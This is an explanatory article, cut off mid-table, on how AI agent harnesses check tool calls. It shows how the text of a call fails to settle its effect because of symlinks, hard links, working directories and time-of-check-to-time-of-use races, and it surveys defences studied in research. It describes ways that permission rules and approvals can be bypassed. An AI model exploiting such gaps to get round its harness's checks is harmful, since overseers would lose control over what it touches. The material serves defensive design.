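# What an AI agent's tool call does: calls, effects and the policies written over them

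## What a tool call is and why its text does not settle its effect

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model does a task by operating other programs, for instance to edit files, run tests or issue refunds. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. For example, a call might name the tool "delete" and give the argument "./build". Another program, the *harness*, reads the request, checks it, runs it and returns the result to the model. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are harnesses for programming work.

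People who use agents want to allow some of these requests and block others, so that they don't lose files or leak passwords. Whether a call does such harm depends partly on facts that its text does not contain, such as which folder the agent is working in or what another program did a second earlier. The text is still the obvious thing to write rules about, because the harness has it before anything happens.

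### The agent loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". Work proceeds in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with ordinary text or with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness checks each call and may ask the user to approve it.
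4. If the call passes, the harness runs it, or hands it to a program that does.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes another call or a final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same sequence, with the application running the code. Neither company's outline of the basic loop includes step 3. Whoever builds the harness adds it, and its form varies. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several modes for that one product. In manual mode, the harness asks the user before file edits and shell commands, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Users can also list commands that the harness should run without asking. A few tools, such as web search, can run on Anthropic's servers, and those calls have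 usually finished by the time the developer's program sees them.

The model never receives the code of a developer's tool. It gets a description beforehand and the result afterwards, so it writes the call from a summary of what the tool does. Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the division of labour in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." They conclude that when evaluators compare a model's calls with a reference call, a high score does not show that anyone had authorised the action or that the desired final state came about.

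### Built-in tools and the shell

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compares six widely used coding harnesses, all of which give the model two ways to reach files.

A built-in tool runs the harness's own code. Claude Code's Edit tool replaces one exact string in a file with another. According to Anthropic's tool reference, the edit fails if the old string is missing, or if it occurs more than once and the call did not ask to replace every occurrence. The outcome therefore depends on what the file contains, but the harness can identify the file before editing it and apply a rule to its path. Zhong and colleagues found that harnesses differ when a built-in tool tries to reach a file outside the project folder. Gemini CLI refuses, Claude Code asks the user and Cursor allows it.

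The other way is the shell, which *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the program that interprets commands. The paper defines a command-line tool as a textual program that runs through the shell. A harness's shell tool takes a line of such commands and passes it on. The agent can then use everything installed on the machine, including compilers and package managers, as well as any script it has written. The commands also make lasting changes to the machine, so its state may differ from one command to the next.

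Built-in tools cover a fixed list of operations, and agents use the shell for the rest. Some recent designs drop the built-in tools and keep only the shell. Zhong and colleagues note that a harness's permission policies on its built-in tools do not apply to shell commands. The harness has only the command string, and the string's effect depends on programs that the harness's developers did not write.

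### Call, state and effect

Let c be the *call text*, meaning the tool name and arguments exactly as the model wrote them. Let σ be the *state*, meaning everything outside the call text that the outcome depends on, including files, links, the folder the agent is working in, settings and remote systems. The *effect*, eff(c, σ), is any change, disclosure or started process that results from running c in σ.

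The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) models a tool's execution as taking two inputs, the arguments and the current state of the environment, and producing two outputs, the feedback to the model and the resulting state. Both outputs matter, because a call that reads a private key may change no files and have its effect entirely in the feedback.

A small formal example comes from *ToolGate* (2026), a system that attaches a logical contract to each tool. One contract covers a tool named ListFiles. It includes a postcondition, a statement that must hold once the tool has run, which requires a folder d and a listing L such that

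d = S[cwd], L = LookupDir(S[fs], d), r = L.

ListFiles takes the current folder d from the state S, looks up the contents of d in the file system that S describes, and returns them as the result r. The call doesn't name the folder, so two identical calls to ListFiles can return entirely different lists.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels a tool PURE if it computes its result from its arguments alone, as a function that adds two numbers does. The effect of calling such a tool, eff(c, σ), is the same in every state, so the text of the call settles it. The effect of calling a tool that touches files or accounts can vary with the state. Also, a call does not always reach the program as the model wrote it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code,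 escape sequences or long text.

A *text rule* is a permission rule whose decision depends only on matching the text of the call c, such as "Allow any command that begins with npm test". An *effect policy* is a rule whose decision depends on the effect, eff(c, σ), regardless of which call produces it. For example, "Never delete the only copy of a file" applies equally to a deletion by a built-in tool, a shell command or a script.

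A text rule must therefore give the same answer to the same call in every state, while an effect policy must give the same answer to two different calls that do the same thing. Zhong and colleagues, who also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describe two problems for text rules: different commands can produce the same effect, and one program can produce different effects depending on its arguments and environment.

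### One call in four states

Let c be the call "delete everything under ./build", with exactly the same text each time. Programmers routinely empty a build folder, which normally holds files that a compiler generated from source code, to force a clean rebuild. Suppose that the project also has a subfolder named "labels" with its own build folder.

| State when the call runs | What ./build is | eff(c, σ) |
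|---|---|---|
| σ₁: the agent is working in the project's main folder | An ordinary folder of compiled files | The compiled files disappear, and the next build recreates them |
| σ₂: the agent is working in "labels" | A different folder, with artwork that exists nowhere else | The artwork is gone for good |
| σ₃: the agent is in the main folder, where ./build is a link | A pointer to a folder that the whole team shares | The team's files disappear |
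| σ₄: the agent is in the main folder, and another program replaced ./build after the user approved the call | A new folder with the only copy of a finished release | The release disappears |

The first source of variation is *what a name refers to*. It accounts for both σ₂ and σ₃, by different routes.

In σ₂ the cause is the *working directory*, the folder from which the system reads relative paths, which are those that do not begin with a slash (Linux manual, *path_resolution(7)*). An agent can easily end up in another folder. According to Anthropic's reference, when the main session of Claude Code successfully changes folder, the change carries over to later shell commands, provided the new folder is within the project or another folder that the user has added. In a subagent, a separate session that handles part of the task, the change never carries over. So the same two commands, "go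 to labels" and then c, empty one folder when the main session issues them and another when a subagent does.

In σ₃ the cause is a *symbolic link*, a file that stores a path and redirects most operations to whatever is at that path. Suppose the delete tool lists what is in ./build and removes the entries one at a time, using paths such as ./build/index.html. According to the Linux manual's *symlink(7)*, Linux follows a link in the directory part of a path in nearly every operation, so each removal deletes an entry in the shared folder. If the tool had instead given the link's own name to the standard rm command, it would have removed only the link, and the team's files would have survived. "Delete ./build" and "delete everything under ./build" therefore have almost the same effect in σ₁ but very different effects in σ₃.

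The second source is *when the call runs*. In σ₄, the user may have looked inside the folder while the state was still σ₁, found only compiled files and reasonably approved the call. Then another program, perhaps a release script, moved the old folder away and put a new one in its place. The user approved eff(c, σ₁) but got eff(c, σ₄). The call text did not change in between, so rereading it would not have revealed the problem.

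The third source is *what the arguments and surroundings cause*. The command "python3 setup.py", which Zhong and colleagues give as an example of an approval request that looks routine, runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. If somebody edits that file, the effect changes while the command stays the same. The surroundings can also change which program a familiar word starts. Claude Code reads the user's shell startup file and applies the functions and options it finds there to the agent's commands. On macOS and Linux, "find" and "grep" start substitute programs that come with Claude Code.

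Arguments fit this group less neatly, since they are part of c and a text rule can inspect them. But their text does not spell out their consequences, so to judge a call by its arguments, the author of the rule has to know what each program does with each argument.

### The policy gap

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, supply a definition that shows what all this means for rules. They treat a policy as a function

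ψ: Σ × A → {permit, deny},

where Σ is the set of possible states and A is the set of concrete tool calls, arguments included. They then separate two policies. The specified policy, π_spec, is the one that somebody wrote down. The required policy, π_req, is the one that the organisation actually needs. The *policy gap* is the set of state-action pairs on which the two disagree:

Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) ∈ Σ × A : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}.

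Their own cases come from customer service. In one, an airline's written policy lets the agent offer compensation to certain customers who complain about a delayed flight and want to change or cancel it. The airline actually means to compensate them for the delay, whether or not they want to change anything. An agent that follows the written policy exactly will therefore refuse some customers who should be compensated. The mismatch comes from careless drafting, and rewording the policy would fix it.

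A text rule is a policy that ignores its first argument, the state. Suppose the required policy permits c only when a rebuild can restore everything lost, so it permits c in σ₁ and denies it in the other three states. A text rule that permits c leaves three pairs in the gap: (σ₂, c), (σ₃, c) and (σ₄, c). A text rule that denies c leaves only (σ₁, c), but the agent is presumably in σ₁ nearly every time, so this rule blocks ordinary work. Better drafting helped with the airline but does not help here, because all four pairs contain the same c and a pattern cannot distinguish them.

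Many harnesses allow a third answer, asking the user. This helps only if the user knows something about σ that the rule does not take into account. Zhong and colleagues observe that approval requests show the command but not its effects on files, so the user often has little more information than the rule used. In σ₄, even a user who opened the folder before answering would have inspected the wrong state.

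An effect policy can tell the four cases apart, because eff(c, σ) differs among them. Applying one requires finding out eff(c, σ) before the harm occurs, which is itself a hard problem. An effect policy also cannot express every rule that an organisation might need. Another airline rule that Choi and colleagues examine grants insured travellers a full refund if they cancel because of health or weather. Two refunds of the same amount to the same account are the same effect, whatever the traveller's reason. To apply the rule as written, the agent must also consult the conversation, which Choi and colleagues count as part of the state.

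## How a name is resolved to a file, and how two names can reach the same one

In σ₂ and σ₃, the path ./build led to a folder the user did not have in mind. Both cases follow from how an operating system turns a path into a file. The same process lets two different paths lead to one file, so a rule that covers only one of them may not protect the file when it is reached by the other.

### Walking a path

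Suppose that a project sits in /home/ana/shop, that the agent is working in that folder, and that "build" inside it is a symbolic link storing the path /srv/team/build. The model asks to read build/../notes.txt. Going by the Linux manual, the kernel (the core of the operating system) proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It picks a starting directory. This path is relative, so the walk starts in the working directory, /home/ana/shop. A path with a leading slash would start at the root directory of the process.
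2. It looks up the first component, "build", in that directory. If "build" were an ordinary folder, the kernel would simply move into it. Since "build" is a link, the kernel first resolves the stored path and moves to the result, /srv/team/build.
3. It reads ".." as the parent of the folder that the walk has reached. That folder is now /srv/team/build, so the kernel moves to /srv/team.
4. It looks up the last component, "notes.txt". This one need not be a folder and need not exist yet, since the call may be about to create it. If it is a link, the kind of operation determines whether the kernel follows it.

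The agent therefore reads /srv/team/notes.txt. A program that simplified the path as text first would remove "build" and ".." and get /home/ana/shop/notes.txt, a different file. Some shells simplify paths this way for their own "change folder" command. In those shells, a user who enters "build" and then types "cd .." returns to the project, but a program started from inside "build" that opens ".." gets /srv/team.

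A link may lead to another link. Linux follows at most 40 links while resolving one path and returns an error if there are more, so a loop of links cannot keep the kernel busy forever.

Mounts also affect which file a path reaches. Mounting attaches a file system, perhaps one on another disk, at an existing folder. The folder's path then leads to the root of the new file system instead of the folder's earlier contents. Linux can also mount an existing folder at a second place (a *bind mount*), which gives the folder two paths without any link. A process can have a private set of mounts, so even a full path starting with a slash may reach different files from two processes on the same machine.

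### Canonical paths and hard links

A *canonical path* is an absolute path with no symbolic link, "." or ".." among its components. A program computes one by walking the given path and recording where it ends up. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, recommends doing this before checking whether a request stays within a permitted folder. In the slides' example, the permitted folder is /repo and the model requests exports/latest. Joined to the folder, the request becomes /repo/exports/latest, which a check on the text alone would accept. But "latest" is a link to /private/payroll. The recommended function resolves both the folder and the joined path and raises an error unless the second result lies under the first, so it rejects the request.

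Two different canonical paths can still reach the same file through *hard links*. A directory is essentially a list that pairs names with files, and a hard link is an additional entry for a file that already has one. Neither entry is the original. Writing to the file through one name changes what is read through the other, and deleting one name leaves the file available under the other.

Let file(p, σ) be the file that path p reaches in state σ, and let canon(p, σ) be its canonical path. For a single process in a single state,

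canon(p, σ) = canon(q, σ) implies file(p, σ) = file(q, σ),

but the converse fails. The kernel can replace a symbolic link's name with the path stored in it, but a hard link contains no path. If /home/ana/shop/a.txt and /home/ana/old/b.txt are hard links to one file, both paths are already canonical, and they differ. Bind mounts cause the same trouble.

A program can check whether two names reach the same file by comparing the internal number the file system assigns to each file, along with the device each file is on. The program can't get a file's other names this way and would have to search the whole volume for them. In practice, hard links are a narrower hazard than symbolic links because they can't cross from one volume to another and most modern file systems don't allow them for folders.

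### How Claude Code's rules treat links

According to Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026, when a requested path goes through a symbolic link, Claude Code checks permissions for both the path that the model requested and the file that it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match it, while a deny rule applies if either does.

In the documentation's example, the user allows reads under ./project and denies reads under ~/.ssh, the folder in the user's home directory that holds keys for logging in to other machines. Inside the project, ./project/key is a symbolic link to ~/.ssh/id_rsa, a private key. The model makes a tool call to read ./project/key.

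| | Allow rule: ./project/** | Deny rule: ~/.ssh/** |
|---|---|---|
| r = ./project/key | Matches | Does not match |
| t = ~/.ssh/id_rsa | Does not match | Matches |
| Does the rule apply? | No, since it needs both | Yes, since one is enough |

The harness blocks the read. If it had checked only r, the allow rule would have applied, the deny rule would not have, and the key would have gone to the model. Even without the deny rule, the allow rule would not apply. According to an earlier edition of the same page, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* from May 2026, the harness falls back to asking the user when a link keeps an allow rule from applying, but blocks the call outright when a deny rule matches.

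The asymmetry errs towards refusal. With one allow rule A and one deny rule D, the harness approves a read through a link only if r and t both match A and neither matches D. A direct request for t needs only t to match A and not D, so a link never gets the model a file that it couldn't have had by asking for the file directly. This guarantee depends on both conditions. If one matching path were enough for an allow rule, a link inside the project would open up any file that no deny rule covered. If a deny rule needed both paths to match, a link with a harmless name would get around it.

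Some of the resulting refusals protect nothing. For example, a link on the user's desktop to an ordinary project file does not match the allow rule, so the user gets a needless question. That seems better than a leaked key, at least as long as the questions are rare enough for people to read them.

The path in a rule can also contain a link. On macOS, /etc is a link to /private/etc. A user who denies reads under /etc presumably wants to protect the files there, whichever path the model uses. Since version 2.1.268, Claude Code on macOS and Linux has also applied such a rule at the real location, so it blocks /private/etc/hosts too. In earlier versions, the rule did not block requests that gave the real location.

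Writing has stricter conditions. If the path to be edited is itself a symbolic link, the Edit and Write tools refuse and direct the model to the link's target. A write can still pass through a link if a folder in its path is one, as with ./build/index.html in σ₃. If such a write would leave the working directories, Claude Code doesn't approve it automatically, even in the mode that otherwise accepts file edits. In auto mode, it asks the user instead of leaving the decision to the classifier, unless an allow rule approves the write. The prompt includes the resolved path, so here the user learns something about the state that wasn't in the call text. Claude Code's file tools refuse an operation if Claude Code can't work out where the path leads. When they open an approved file, they also check that its path still resolves to the same place.

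This scheme does not cover hard links. If ./project/key were a hard link to the private key, r and t would be the same path inside the project, so under the documented conditions the allow rule would apply and the deny rule would not.

### Where a rule's own path begins

The path in a permission rule needs a starting point too, and in Claude Code the starting point depends on where the user put the rule. A pattern with a single leading slash, such as /secrets/**, does not begin at the root of the file system, as a Linux path would. Anthropic's documentation ties it to a folder associated with the settings file that contains the rule:

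| Settings that hold the rule | Folder that /secrets/** covers |
|---|---|
| The user's personal settings | ~/.claude/secrets |
| The local settings for one project | "secrets" in the session's primary working directory |
| A project's shared settings, in a session that runs in a worktree (an extra checkout of the repository) | "secrets" in that worktree |

In a user's personal settings, a deny rule for /secrets/** covers only a folder inside ~/.claude. If a user moved the rule there from a project's settings to cover every project, it would no longer apply to any project. To name a fixed place, the user has to begin the pattern with two slashes or with ~/. The May edition described the single-slash pattern as relative to the project root, so the documented meaning of a rule in personal settings changed within half a year, although the rule's text stayed the same.

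Patterns without a leading slash are matched relative to the current directory, but their reach differs between allow and deny rules. In an allow rule, src/** covers only the "src" folder directly inside the current directory, while in a deny rule it covers every folder of that name at any depth below. This favours refusal, as does the treatment of links.

### Assignment when two names share a cell

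Two names for the same object are *aliases*. People trying to prove things about programs encountered them decades before there were agents, when two variables could refer to the same memory cell, much as two paths can refer to the same file. Their results are precise enough to be useful here.

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules for deducing what a program does from its text. In today's notation, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. His axiom for assignment is

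{Q[e/x]} x := e {Q}.

The command x := e stores the value of the expression e in the variable x, and Q[e/x] is the statement Q with every x replaced by e. For Q to be true after the command, Q[e/x] must have been true before it. For example, if the command is x := x + 1 and Q is "x = 5", then Q[e/x] is "x + 1 = 5", so x must have been 4 beforehand.

Now let the command be x := 4 and let Q be "y = 3". There is no x in Q to replace, so the axiom gives

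{y = 3} x := 4 {y = 3}.

This holds if x and y are separate variables, but it fails if they name the same cell. Suppose that cell holds 3. The precondition is true, but the assignment puts 4 in the cell, which makes "y = 3" false.

Hoare avoided the problem by requiring x to be the identifier of "a simple variable". He listed pointers (variables that hold the address of another cell) among the features that "present real difficulty", along with parameters passed by name, where a procedure works directly on the expression its caller supplied. He also pointed out that anyone can check by syntax alone whether a line of a proof is an instance of the axiom. That check is enough only if substitution replaces every name for the cell, but substitution replaces only x. A text rule that protects /srv/team/build has the same weakness in σ₃, where the call uses the path ./build instead.

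### The frame rule

One repair is to add "x and y are different cells" to the precondition for every pair of names that might refer to the same cell. *Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) uses a short program that reverses a linked list in place to show how badly this scales. While the program runs, i leads to the part still to be reversed and j to the part already reversed. A proof needs a clause stating that only the end marker can be reached from both i and j. If the surrounding program has a third list, x, that the reversal doesn't use, the proof needs more clauses to keep x separate from i and j.

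Separation logic, which Reynolds developed with Peter O'Hearn and others, builds the requirement into a new kind of "and", written ∗. P ∗ R is true of a stretch of memory if the memory can be split into two parts with no address in common, with P true of one part and R true of the other. If x ↦ 3 means "the memory consists of one cell, at address x, containing 3", then (x ↦ 3) ∗ (y ↦ 3) can be true only if x and y are different addresses. The three lists can therefore be described by three statements joined by ∗, without the clauses about reachability.

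O'Hearn's *frame rule* uses this connective to extend what one has proved about a command to a larger memory:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

provided that C modifies no variable occurring free in R (roughly, no variable that R mentions). An older rule had the same form with an ordinary "and" in place of ∗. Reynolds shows it failing on a command that writes 4 to the cell at address x. The older rule would let one add "the cell at address y contains 3" both before and after, which is false if x = y. With ∗, the precondition already excludes that case.

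The side condition prevents a different problem. Let R be y ↦ 3 and let C be the assignment y := 7, which accesses no memory cell (Reynolds keeps variables separate from addressable memory). The cell still contains 3 afterwards, but y no longer gives its address, so R has become false. Similarly, the change of working directory in σ₂ changed what ./build referred to without altering any file.

The rule is sound because C can't change anything that R depends on. In separation logic, {P} C {Q} also requires that C, started in memory where P is true, never touches an address that isn't in use. If P ∗ R is true, the memory can be split into h₀, where P is true, and h₁, where R is true. C could run on h₀ alone without a fault, so h₀ must contain every existing cell that C uses. When h₁ is also present, C does the same things and leaves h₁ unchanged. Afterwards, Q is true of whatever h₀ has become,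 and R is still true of h₁ because the side condition keeps the variables in R fixed.

This lets one study a command once, looking only at what it uses, and rely on the result in any larger setting. O'Hearn calls the variables and memory that a command actually uses its *footprint*. The idea also suits tools, whose makers can declare what each may read or write. If "delete everything under ./build" touches only files that are separate from the team's files, the team's files survive, and nobody needs to list them.

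Someone still has to establish the separation. It does not hold in σ₃, so the frame rule yields no conclusion there. Sharing can also be deliberate and harmless. Reynolds considers a procedure that copies a tree and works equally well when two branches share a part. The obvious specification is too weak to prove the procedure correct, because it would allow copying one branch to change the shared part and so spoil the other branch. The branches overlap, so the frame rule doesn't apply. Reynolds therefore strengthens the specification to require that the procedure preserve every property the existing memory had.

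### What no analysis can decide

A proof in separation logic usually needs close human guidance. It would be more convenient if a program could find aliases by reading another program's code. This task has two versions. Two names *may* alias at a point in a program if they refer to the same object there in at least one execution, and they *must* alias if they do so in every execution.

Landi (1992), in *Undecidability of Static Analysis*, proved that neither the may-alias nor the must-alias problem has a general solution for languages with "if" statements, loops, memory allocated during the run and recursive data structures such as linked lists. Ramalingam (1994), in *The Undecidability of Aliasing*, gave simpler proofs of the same results. If two names may alias, a search through possible executions will eventually confirm it, because one execution is enough to show it. If they don't, the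 search may run forever. Must-alias is harder because confirming it means covering every execution, and there may be infinitely many. No procedure can eventually confirm every true case, even if it is allowed to run forever on the false ones. Landi's results hold even if every path through the program can occur, so the difficulty is not only in working out which branches can never run.

These theorems still allow approximate answers. Smaragdakis and Balatsouras (2015), in *Pointer Analysis*, survey methods that compute, usually in polynomial time, a set of objects that each variable might refer to. In their first example, two functions each create an object and pass it to a third function, which returns whatever it receives. Each caller therefore gets its own object back. A standard analysis combines everything passed to the third function and treats all of it as returned to both callers,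 so it reports the two real results along with two spurious ones, in which each caller gets the other's object. Reporting too many aliases is the safer error for a policy that protects a file, since the policy can treat each possible alias as real and refuse somewhat too often, as Claude Code's rules for links do.

The theorems also do not prevent a harness from checking particular paths in the current state of the file system. Before a built-in tool opens a file, the harness can resolve the path, following at most 40 symbolic links on Linux, and compare the result with the protected file. The undecidable problem concerns all the executions of a program that has not yet run. A harness faces it when a tool call would start a script, because the script may construct the relevant file names as it runs.

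## What can change between the check and the act

A path that a harness has resolved may lead somewhere else by the time the call runs. In σ₄, another program swapped the folder after the user approved the call, so the call deleted a release instead of compiled files. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) fault, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed.

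### The classic fault in file access

Some Unix programs run with more privileges than the person who starts them. When the person names a file for such a program to write to, the program should write to it only if the person could have done so without its help. Unix has a system call, access, that seems made for this check. It takes a path and reports whether the person may use the file there. The program then gives the same path to another system call, open. The kernel looks up the path once for each call, and the two lookups may end at different files if somebody changes a link or a folder in between. In that case, the program uses its own greater privileges to write to a file it hasn't checked.

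Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, described the general class as flaws in which "the binding of a name to an object changes between repeated references". They also devised a method for detecting possible cases and found a previously unreported one. In the path notation above, the program checks file(p, σ_c) and then acts on file(p, σ_u), where p is the same path both times and σ_c and σ_u are the states at the check and at the use.

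Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no fix for this pair of calls is both portable (usable across Unix systems) and deterministic (certain to work) unless the system calls themselves change. They proposed a probabilistic defence instead. A year later, in a paper also called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues defeated both that defence and a stronger randomised version with very high probability. They concluded that privileged Unix programs must never use `access`.

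### Binding the check to the act

A program avoids the fault if its check and its use are guaranteed to apply to the same object, or if nothing can happen between them.

To make sure it acts on the same object it checked, a program can open the file first, inspect it, and do the rest of its work through the open file. The system keeps the open file attached to that object, whatever happens to the name. If the harness in σ₄ had opened ./build while the user was looking at it and deleted the contents through that open folder, it would have emptied the old folder, wherever the other program had moved it, and the release would have survived. But other programs can still change the contents of an open folder. If the other program had copied the release into the existing folder, the harness would still have deleted it.

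The alternative is to make the check and the use a single *atomic* step, one that no other program can interrupt. For example, a web service may accept a change with the version number the client last saw, and apply the change only if that version is still current. The privileged program described above can temporarily give up its extra privileges and open the file as the user, so that the kernel checks permission as part of opening it. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sum up such remedies as "Avoid check then use on mutable references", and advise keeping any remaining check close to the operation that depends on it.

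Claude Code follows the second half of that rule. According to Anthropic, when one of its file tools opens an approved file, the tool confirms that the path still resolves to the location that passed the permission check. This catches a link that someone has redirected since the approval. As described, the check concerns the location, so it would not catch a different file at the same location or new contents in the same file. The Edit tool gives some protection against new contents, because it fails if the text it is supposed to replace is gone. Neither safeguard covers a program that the agent starts through the shell, because that program resolves its own paths.

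### What fills the gap when an agent acts

In an ordinary program, the check and the use may be a few lines of code apart, but an agent reads something with one tool call, the model reasons about the result, and the agent acts with another call. Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning step in a browser agent at 5 to 15 seconds. If a person has to approve the action, the gap may last for hours. The agent's check is often just a conclusion the model drew from what it read, such as that a price is low enough. Nothing can repeat that check later unless somebody has recorded the condition in a form a program can test.

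*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in agents. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, is built from AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Lilienthal and Hong removed the tasks about prompt injection (instructions planted in what the agent reads) and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. They then checked each task's reference sequence of tool calls by hand for a call that reads something and a later one that assumes it has not changed. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable, meaning that a change at the wrong moment could spoil the task, not that anyone had exploited the gap.

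With GPT-4o as the agent's model, they tried three defences:

- *Rewriting the request.* A model reworded the user's request to encourage fresh checks and single-step actions. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that the requests were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan.
- *Monitoring pairs of calls.* GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked every ordered pair of tools that could form a check followed by a use. A monitor then watched for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and only 14% in the sequences that the agent itself produced. The descriptions alone were not enough, since whether a pair is dangerous also depends on the request and the plan.
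- *Fusing tools.* A single tool carried out both calls of a vulnerable pair, so the model did no reasoning in between. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

Fusing had by far the largest effect, although it still left a gap of 0.07 seconds. It also seems to suit only pairs of calls where the model does not have to judge the first result before choosing the second call.

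With all three defences in place, the share of executed trajectories (complete runs of a task) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five of the 66 tasks. The starting figure is puzzling because the agent had produced vulnerable plans for 55 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain the difference, but a monitor that caught 14% of 56 vulnerable tasks and raised no false alarms would report about eight. The 12% may therefore count only the runs that the monitor detected, in which case both figures omit most of the vulnerable runs.

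Few researchers had followed this up by mid-2026. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by the mechanism they study and put only two, *Mind the Gap* and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues, under TOCTOU. Rashidi attributes the flaws described in both papers, and in some work on permissions and tool registration, to one design error: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever".

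### Web pages that change while the model thinks

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate web pages. Their definition is close to that of Bishop and Dilger, with a page in place of the file system. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The fault occurs if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u),

where s_c is the page when the agent observed it and s_u is the page when the agent acts. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement can load over the spot that the agent has already decided to click.

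The tests used nine artificial pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change. In some cases the layout moved or something covered the target. In others a value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy at $600 or less. In the rest, a login code or a puzzle expired before the agent could submit its answer. Seven agents failed on all three kinds. The other three withstood layout changes, but not changed values or expiry. They select a page element by its identity instead of clicking at screen coordinates, so if the element disappears, their action typically fails instead of landing on something else. Selecting the right button doesn't help if the price next to it has changed.

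Jiang and colleagues then added a defence to a sample agent from OpenAI. While the model plans, a monitor records changes to the page, and the agent abandons the action if there are any. The fault occurred in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it, over ten runs of each. Warning the model in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model still chose its action from an old observation.

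The final check leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. Browsers offer no way to close this gap completely. Jiang and colleagues suggest an interface through which an agent would submit an action with a precondition, and the browser would act only if the precondition still held. The defence will also sometimes stop the agent unnecessarily, because many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement.

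### Approvals that go stale

An approval can expire without an attacker or an unusual event. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They rechecked approved actions against the same rule eight simulation steps later and found that between 3.4% and 24.7% had become inadmissible, depending on the system. A step has no fixed duration, but for a controller that acts four times a second, eight steps would last two seconds, and a language model could easily take that long to review an action. The checker in this comparison was a fixed rule, so the results don't include a model's errors of judgement.

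Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime of roughly m/v steps, where m is the distance between a measured quantity and its limit, and v is the quantity's recent average change per step. If a network may lose at most 10% of its packets, now loses 6%, and has lately been changing by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. The lifetime is an estimate, so a sudden jump can push the quantity past its limit before the approval expires. Part of the improvement may come from blocking more actions.

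Agents that share a resource can invalidate each other's approvals. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Either transfer alone would stay within the limit, but both together would bring the day's spending to 11 credits.

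| Step | Event | Team's total after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy engine checks A's transfer: 9 + 1 is within the limit, so it allows the transfer | 9 |
| 2 | The policy engine checks B's transfer: 9 + 1 is within the limit, so it allows the transfer | 9 |
| 3 | A's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | B's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both checks were correct when the engine made them. The transfers draw on separate accounts, so a comparison of the accounts they change would reveal no conflict. The conflict arises because A's transfer changes the total that the policy reads when it decides about B. Peng and Wu define such a *policy-induced conflict* between operations i and j as

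Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅,

where Wᵢ is what the effect of i may write and Rⱼ is what the policy reads in order to decide about j. The footprint of an operation must therefore include what its authorisation depends on, as well as what the operation itself touches.

If a person has to approve A's transfer, the same problem becomes a *stale approval*. The request reaches a manager when the team has spent 9 credits, and B's transfer goes through before the manager approves A's. Acting on that approval would bring the total to 11, although the manager judged the request correctly on the facts available at the time.

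The system can apply the policy again after the manager answers, which prevents the overspending but discards the manager's decision. Or it can reserve 1 credit when it sends the request to the manager, so that it refuses B's transfer at once and A's can go through. Locking the whole system would also work, but unrelated transfers would then have to wait for the manager too.

Peng and Wu require that the outcome match the result of running the operations one at a time in some order, with the policy applied just before each effect. No such order allows both transfers. They built MasuGate to enforce this condition and tested it with 256 transfers competing for a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through with no coordination between check and effect, compared with exactly 50 under MasuGate. In a test where pending approvals faced competitors for the same budgets, reapplying the policy invalidated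 every pending approval, while reservations preserved them all.

The guarantee holds only if every change to the budget passes through MasuGate and the service can tie the decision to the effect. Many outside services can't take part in a database transaction, and with those services the system may not receive confirmation of whether a call succeeded.

### Commit-time authorization

Reserving money suits budgets, but an approval may depend on many other things, such as the version of a document or the cancellation of a related task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a general condition, *commit-time authorization*, that applies at the last point where a system can still withhold an effect. At that point, the system must have at least one complete and current justification for exactly that effect. A full justification has five parts, of which a policy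 may leave out any but the grant and the binding:

| Part | What must be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers the exact effect | Approval 3, to change the status of ticket 42, is still in force |
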